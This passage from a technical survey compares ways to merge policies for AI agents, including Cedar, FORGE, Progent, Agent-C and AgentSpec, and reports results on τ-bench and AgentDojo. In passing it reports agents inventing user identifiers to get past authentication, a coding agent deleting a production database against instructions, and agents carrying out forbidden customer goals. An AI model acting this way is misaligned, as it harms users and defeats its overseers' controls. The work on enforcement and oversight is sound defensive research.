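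The intermediate decisions are useful. When Pathak and Jain limited the system to "allow" and "deny", it wrongly acted against 8.9% of legitimate operations, up from 1.1%, because it had to deny borderline cases. Their method for combining confidence scores is less convincing, since it takes the highest score whichever policy it came from. A denial with confidence 0.5 and an approval with confidence 0.95 therefore combine into a denial with confidence 0.95.

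Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, apply the same idea to a whole list of settings. For example:

| Setting | Bank | Regulator | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security profile | high | medium | high |
| Tools | look up, transfer, email | look up, transfer, report | look up, transfer |
| Budget for running the agent | 20 euros | 10 euros | 10 euros |
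| Human approval | not required | required | required |
| Evidence to record | log entry | customer's identity | both |

Tripathi and colleagues prove that combining two valid policies always gives a valid policy. The order and grouping of the policies don't matter, and combining a policy with itself changes nothing. The combined policy is the least restrictive one that respects both. These results follow because each setting has its own operation for picking the stricter of two values.

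Such policies are not closed under "or". Suppose the agent may follow either the bank's terms or the regulator's. The strictest single policy that covers both sets of terms allows all four tools, sets a budget of 20 euros and requires no human approval. It lets the agent use the report tool without approval, which neither party allowed. Single intervals have the same problem, since they are closed under intersection but not union.

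In Tripathi and colleagues' evaluation, the system intervened in 94.8% of events that violated a policy, and the agents completed 86.9% of their tasks. The researchers also point out that their guarantees depend on correct information about each action. If the system mislabels a confidential document, a correctly combined policy can still allow a leak.

### Settling conflicts in advance

Choosing the strictest answer, as deny-overrides does, doesn't resolve the conflict between granting requests and respecting maintenance, because blocking the grant breaks the customer's rule. Deny-overrides works for permissions, where refusal is always acceptable, but an obligation can make refusal a violation.

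In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) proposes that people settle such conflicts before the system runs. SARC stands for "State, Action Space, Reward, Constraints", and its constraints come from laws, contracts and operating rules. It joins hard constraints with "and". If an action needs authority from several principals (the people or organisations the agents act for), all of them must agree by default. A designer who wants any one of them to be enough, as in a medical emergency, has to declare this.

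When principals disagree, the specification must already set out whose rule takes precedence, or the system refers the case to a person. Besanson rejects letting agents negotiate a solution in natural language because nobody could audit the result. For the payments assistant, the specification would have to state whether a request or maintenance takes precedence, or who decides.

When one agent delegates to another, the second agent acts only with the authority that every agent and principal in the chain shares. If they share none, the workflow stops. This prevents an agent from getting around a restriction by passing the task to a less restricted agent, but a long chain can end up with no shared authority.

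The methods place different demands on a language:

| Method | What it needs | Does the result stay in the language? | Does the order of merging matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked rules, skipping conflicts | "and" and a test for conflicts | yes | yes, and so does grouping |
| Pooled rulebooks | violation scores and priorities | yes | no |
| One rulebook below another | violation scores and priorities | yes | yes |
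| Minimum-violation planning | violation scores, a ranking and a model of possible plans | no, the result is a plan | only through the ranking |
| Belief merging by total distance | a measure of distance between outcomes | not always | not if done all at once |
| Majority voting | separate votes on each rule | yes, if it has "and", but the rules may conflict | no |
| Deny-overrides | a ranking of decisions | yes | no |
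| Tripathi and colleagues' algebra | a stricter-of-two operation for each setting | yes | no |

### When strictness accumulates

The main advantage of strict merging is predictability. A bank that has approved a set of restrictions knows that no other party's policy can loosen them. But for the same reason, no later policy can correct a restriction that is too tight, so someone has to find the original and change it.

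Restrictions that are reasonable separately can together leave an agent with few or no permitted actions. If ten parties each forbid 10% of an agent's possible actions and their choices are independent, about 35% of the actions remain. If each forbids a different 10%, none remain. Tripathi and colleagues' algebra treats a policy with no tools and no budget as valid, so its closure theorem doesn't rule out this outcome. Their completion rate also doesn't show how performance changes as more parties add policies.

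Rules that require actions can also combine to prevent something useful. In an example from Feng and colleagues, one rule requires a robot to call support within 10 minutes of a user's fall, and another requires it to leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. The robot therefore has to leave within 25 minutes of the fall, but the stakeholders wanted it to stay for at least 30. In one of the nine case studies, the tool found that the rules for a driver-attention monitoring system prevented it from achieving two of its main purposes.

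Companies can guard against this by listing the tasks that must remain possible and testing the merged rules against the list whenever a party adds a rule. Feng and colleagues' check does this for single traces by testing whether any trace completes the task and obeys all the rules. If success also depends on what users do, the company has to test realizability, as the maintenance example shows.

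Tests for conflicts need to come before enforcement. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), for example, presents a system for governing robots but proves its guarantees only for policies without contradictory rules. If a conflict remains, strict merging is a reasonable default for actions that the agent can safely refuse. For obligations, the parties need a ranking or a person who can decide before the deadline.

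## Do today's policy languages for AI agents support merging?

Operators of tool-using agents can write rules in AgentSpec, Agent-C, FORGE, Progent or Cedar, all of which accept rules from two authors in one file. But in FORGE, Progent and Cedar, the merged file can allow an action that one author's own file would have blocked. Only Progent and Cedar come with a solver that reliably detects this.

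### Five languages

In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, for example when the agent is about to make a transfer or finish its task. The check is a list of conditions that must all hold, any of which can be negated. Each condition is a program function that can read the whole trace so far. The enforcement stops the agent, asks the user, makes the model reconsider or carries out a fixed action. In one example, a transfer to anyone except a verified family member needs the user's approval. A check has no "or", but two rules with the same trigger and enforcement act as one. Rule writers can therefore express any combination of conditions with "and", "or" and "not" by splitting it into several rules.

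Kamath and colleagues call their system Agent-C. Its rules describe traces of tool calls, using these building blocks:

- Forall and Exists: every call to a tool, or at least one, meets a condition.
- Before: each call to one tool needs an earlier call to another.
- After: each call to one tool needs a later call to another.
- Seq: some call to one tool comes before some call to another.

Authors can join these with "and", "or" and "not", and Agent-C translates the result into first-order logic. But the language isn't fully closed under "not". A Before rule may use the output of an earlier call, for example to require that the authenticated user owns the order. Agent-C rejects the negation of such a rule because it could depend on outputs that don't exist yet.

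*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) introduces FORGE, which uses Datalog with recursion and negation. Its rules use facts about earlier events to derive verdicts such as Allow(a) and Deny(a) for a proposed action a. FORGE also records which events may have influenced which others, so a recursive rule can block an email to an outsider if the email may depend on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file, however many steps lie in between.

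In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a policy is a list of "allow" and "forbid" rules about tool names and arguments. A rule might allow Slack messages only to a user called alice. Progent blocks every call that matches no rule. A language model writes the first policy from the user's task and proposes updates as the agent learns more.

Cedar's "permit" and "forbid" rules each cover a principal (whoever makes the request), an action and a resource, and can include conditions built with "and", "or" and "not". According to *Cedar*, the order of the rules doesn't affect the decision.

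### Pooled permissions

Suppose the bank's Cedar file permits authenticated customers to transfer up to 500 euros, and a branch's file permits business customers to transfer any amount. Neither file contains a "forbid" rule. In the merged file, one matching permission is enough, so a business customer can transfer 10,000 euros without authenticating, a request the bank's file alone would have denied.

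Let A₁ and A₂ be the sets of requests that match the two files' "permit" rules, and F₁ and F₂ the sets that match their "forbid" rules. The merged file allows (A₁ ∪ A₂) ∖ (F₁ ∪ F₂), but only the requests in (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∖ (F₁ ∪ F₂) are allowed by both files. Cedar can express this smaller set too, if an engineer keeps all the "forbid" rules and replaces the "permit" rules with one that requires both files' permission conditions. So Cedar is closed under intersection, but pasting two files together doesn't compute the intersection.

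Authors can avoid the problem by writing their limits as "forbid" rules, which always override rules that allow a request. An operator can also evaluate the two files separately and require both to allow a request.

If the operator merges the files, Cedar's symbolic compiler can check the result with the inclusion test that Vatsa and colleagues apply to generated policies. The operator runs this test once for each author, with the merged file on the left. In the example, the check against the bank's file fails and returns a request such as the 10,000-euro transfer. Such checks are fast. In *Cedar*'s experiments, analysis questions took 75 milliseconds on average to encode and solve.

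Errors can also make a merged Cedar file more permissive. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores any rule whose evaluation fails. If the bank forbids transfers when the request's risk score is too high, but the branch's application doesn't supply a risk score, Cedar skips the prohibition. Cedar's validator catches most such errors if it has a schema listing the data in each request, so policy authors should agree on one before they merge their rules.

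Progent's allow lists pool the same way. Its solver compares each proposed policy with the current one. Progent applies an update automatically if it only removes permissions, and asks for approval if it adds any. On AgentDojo, 6% of updates needed approval. Shi and colleagues designed this check for updates during a session, but an operator could use it for merging by treating the bank's file as the current policy and the merged file as the update. They define an expansion as a strictly larger set of allowed calls, which doesn't cover an update that removes some calls and adds others. Merging often produces such updates, and the guarantee holds only if the check treats them as expansions.

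### Shared names in FORGE

FORGE has a further problem, because one author's rules can change the meaning of another's. Suppose the bank blocks transfers without approval, and the branch's file defines approval for its own purposes:

- bank: Deny(a) :- Transfer(a), not HasApproval(a).
- branch: HasApproval(a) :- ManagerOnDuty(a).

The symbol ":-" means "if". In the merged file, the bank's rule no longer blocks transfers while a manager is on duty. Dan exploited the same weakness when he added Amy's consent to a shared specification, but here the problem can arise by accident. Giving "deny" priority over "allow" doesn't help, because the merged rules never derive the denial.

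Some pairs of valid rule files can't be merged. FORGE requires stratified negation, meaning no predicate may depend on its own negation, even indirectly. One file may define trusted users as those who aren't suspicious, and another may define suspicious users as those who aren't trusted. Each file is valid, but together they make "trusted" depend on "not trusted". The set of valid rule files is therefore not closed under pooling.

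The operator can fix both problems by renaming each author's helper predicates, as Zave and Jackson did with "manager", so that the files share only the recorded facts and final verdicts. The operator must still choose what happens to actions that no rule allows or denies. If the regulator lists only prohibitions and the bank lists only permissions, blocking these actions respects both, while allowing them overrides the bank.

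Palumbo and colleagues note that tools can check Datalog policies for contradictions and redundant rules before deployment, but that these checks are not always complete when the rules are recursive. No algorithm can decide in general whether one recursive Datalog program derives everything that another does. A tool can therefore prove that some merged policy files are no weaker than each of their parts, but it cannot settle the question for every merged file.

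### Agent-C and AgentSpec

Merging is simplest in Agent-C. An operator joins two specifications with "and", so nobody has to prove that the merged specification is at least as strict as each part.

Agent-C also checks the rules jointly while the agent runs. Before each tool call, a solver tests whether the trace including that call can still be continued in a way that satisfies the whole specification. Agent-C rejects the call if the solver finds no such continuation or gives no answer within two minutes. Like a joint monitor, it can detect a conflict between two rules before either is broken. But the continuation may depend on the customer cooperating, so the test shows that the rules are satisfiable, but not that they are realizable.

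AgentSpec applies the enforcements of every rule whose trigger and check are met, but its definition doesn't set their order, which can matter. In Wang and colleagues' formal semantics, "stop" makes "finish" the last action in the trace, and an enforcement that adds a fixed action puts it at the end. The agent stops only if the last action is "finish". Taken literally, this means the agent continues if the bank's rule stops it and the regulator's rule then adds a notification, but stops if the rules apply in the opposite order. An implementation could halt at the first "stop", but authors who merge their files need to know which behaviour they will get.

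AgentSpec has no tool for comparing rule files, and no such tool could work in every case, because a condition can be any program.

| Language | Operators | Effect of putting two files together | What wins | Can a solver prove that the merged file is no weaker than each part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | "and" and "not"; "or" through several rules | every triggered rule applies | not defined | no |
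| Agent-C | "and", "or" and "not", with limits on negating rules about outputs or tool state | intersection, if joined with "and" | both must hold | not needed |
| FORGE | "and", "or", stratified "not" and recursion | can loosen, through permissions or shared names | deny, then allow, then a default | not always |
| Progent | allow and forbid rules with conditions on arguments | can loosen, through permissions | a call that matches no rule is blocked | yes |
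| Cedar | "and", "or" and "not" on one request | can loosen, through permissions | forbid, then permit, otherwise deny | yes |

### The payments rules in Agent-C

All three payments rules have a counterpart in Agent-C. If *transfer* and *email* are the only tools that send anything, the merged specification is:

```
Before(transfer(), True, auth(), True)
and After(transfer(id = x), True, log(id = y), x == y)
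and not Seq(revoke(), True, transfer(), True)
and not Seq(revoke(), True, email(), True)
```

The second line is more precise than the regulator's LTL formula because it requires a separate entry for each transfer, with a matching reference number. However, Agent-C can't make the agent write the entry. If the model ends the session too early, Agent-C only records that the session ended in an error.

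The customer's rule depends on a record of the revocation, but Agent-C's traces contain tool calls, and a customer revokes access by sending a message. Kamath and colleagues dealt with a similar gap by adding a tool that only records the user's approval. A *revoke* tool could work the same way, but the customer's rule would never apply if the model didn't call it.

The solver can also delay the record of an event. Suppose again that log entries count as sends and that the customer revokes access between a transfer and its log entry. Agent-C would reject the call to *revoke* until the agent had written the entry, because no continuation would satisfy the merged rule. The trace would then show the entry before the revocation, which would hide the violation. It would be safer for the surrounding software to record events that the agent doesn't control.

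Barke and Murali (2026) describe a related difficulty in *Agents as Software*. Suppose a rule forbids acquiring a resource twice without releasing it in between, and an agent hands its resource to a sub-agent. Compliance can then depend on whether the log records the parent's release before or after the sub-agent's work. People who merge their rules therefore have to agree on how to produce the log as well as on the names in it.

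### The payments rules in Cedar

In Cedar, only the bank's and the customer's rules can be stated:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
unless { context has authenticated && context.authenticated };

forbid (principal,
        action in [Action::"transfer", Action::"email"], resource)
unless { context has revoked && !context.revoked };
```

These two rules only forbid, so they need a "permit" rule alongside them. The "has" tests make a missing value block the action. Without them, a missing value would cause an error and Cedar would ignore the prohibition.

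Cedar doesn't store earlier requests, so the application must track authentication and revocation and supply both values each time. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that access control in general can remove a kind of action altogether but usually can't take into account what the agent has already done.

Cedar can't express the regulator's rule because it has to decide on a transfer before the transfer's log entry can exist. The closest substitute forbids a new transfer while an earlier one lacks an entry. This stops the agent from making two transfers in a row and logging them together, but the last transfer of a session may still remain unlogged. FORGE has the same limitation because it evaluates each action based on past events.

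AgentSpec comes closer to enforcing the regulator's rule. An AgentSpec rule can run when the agent is about to finish, check for unlogged transfers, and write the missing entries.

Progent can handle the other two rules through policy updates. Allowing transfers after authentication expands the policy, so it needs approval, while removing the sending tools after revocation takes effect automatically. But the language model has to propose both updates.

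### How well enforcement works

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C in December 2025 on τ-bench, where a language model plays a customer who needs help with orders or flights. They translated the benchmark's written policies into Agent-C and ran 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks three times each. Conformance is the share of tasks without a policy violation, and utility is the share that the agent also completed correctly.

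With Agent-C, every model reached 100% conformance. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 93% on retail tasks and 70% on airline tasks, and GPT-5 reached 92% and 71%. Utility rose less. On retail tasks, it rose from 76.5% to 80.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 71% to 73.6% for GPT-5. On airline tasks, it rose from 42% to 43.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 38% to 42.8% for GPT-5. In 17 other retail tasks, the simulated customer pursued a forbidden goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the customer wanted in 29% of these runs without Agent-C and in none with it.

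Newer models have since replaced both of these. Perfect conformance should carry over to them, because it follows from the way Agent-C rejects calls, but the gains in utility may not. Perfect conformance also does not mean that the formal rules capture everything in the written policy.

Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with AgentSpec on the same policies. With the open model Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec reached 84% conformance and 37% utility on retail tasks, while Agent-C reached 100% and 53%. On airline tasks, AgentSpec had slightly higher utility, 39% against 36%.

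Other experiments show that enforcement can reduce task completion much more. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo with a GPT-4o agent that received repeated reminders of the user's request. FORGE cut the rate of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also cut the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%. But on τ²-bench, a newer version of τ-bench, FORGE raised the average success rate of three more recent models from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks.

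Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and report a more extreme case. In one τ-bench study, a system blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents found other unsafe routes, such as inventing user identifiers to get past authentication. Agent-C makes the model generate a permitted call after rejecting an unpermitted one, and Dantas and colleagues attribute its better results to this. The 5% figure comes from a single study, and they give seven of their nine main findings the lowest rating for certainty.

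None of these results shows how agents perform under rules from several independent authors. Agent-C and FORGE were each tested with one prepared policy at a time. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) argues that enforcement tools more widely also handle one policy at a time, although companies need their agents to obey several overlapping policies at once.

### Translating requirements

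Someone has to translate rules into a formal language before they can be merged formally, and Dantas and colleagues consider this translation the main bottleneck. On a benchmark for translating descriptions of planning problems, GPT-4o's output was syntactically valid in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%.

These figures come from planning problems and an old model, so they are weak evidence of how well current models write policies. Vatsa and colleagues' system produced Cedar policies that matched the reference policies in 89% of cases. Even at that rate, if a bank, a regulator and a customer each have a policy translated and the errors are independent, all three policies are correct only about 70% of the time.

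Comparing the merged file with its parts can't reveal these errors, so Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking the formal rules against the original text to find requirements that no rule covers and rules that no requirement justifies.

### Specifications in ordinary language

Many rules for AI systems are written only in ordinary language. Developers describe how a model should behave in published model specifications and constitutions, and operators put instructions in prompts. Ordinary language is trivially closed under every operation, since anyone can write "follow both documents" or "do the opposite". But nobody has defined exactly which traces such a text allows, so no algorithm can test whether two documents conflict or whether one is stricter than the other.

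Suppose the bank's document requires authentication before every transfer, and the customer's instructions are to pay the rent immediately in an emergency. An engineer can paste the two texts together without an error message. If an emergency arises before the customer has authenticated, the model decides which instruction to follow. Constitutional AI trains models on a constitution of 58 written principles. Dantas and colleagues note that two of these principles may conflict, and that no one can prove compliance with any of them because the constitution has no formal semantics.

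*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked for such conflicts in existing specifications. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values and compared the responses of twelve leading models. They found principles that contradict each other, ambiguous wording, and guidance too coarse to distinguish better responses from worse ones. Where the models disagreed strongly, they violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often as elsewhere.

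*Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that some of the disagreement in the study was between models trained on the same specification. When principles conflict, the resolution depends on the training algorithm and the people who rate responses, and it may differ each time.

Companies could use the same method on a merged document. They would generate situations in which one party's text conflicts with another's, then rewrite the passages that models interpret differently. This can reveal conflicts but can't show that none remain, and models may all misinterpret a passage in the same way.

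Pasted texts also don't enforce anything. Baracaldo calls instructions in a prompt "Pretty Please policy enforcement" and describes a coding agent that deleted a production database after it was clearly told not to change anything. Kaptein and colleagues argue that prompts make violations less likely but can't prevent them.

Some systems combine the two approaches by using formal rules with conditions written in ordinary language, which a language model judges. Barke and Murali point out that there is still no formal account of how such conditions relate to one another. If the bank blocks "suspicious" payments and the customer requires "urgent" ones to go through, a solver can find that the rules conflict when a payment is both, but it can't determine how often payments are both.
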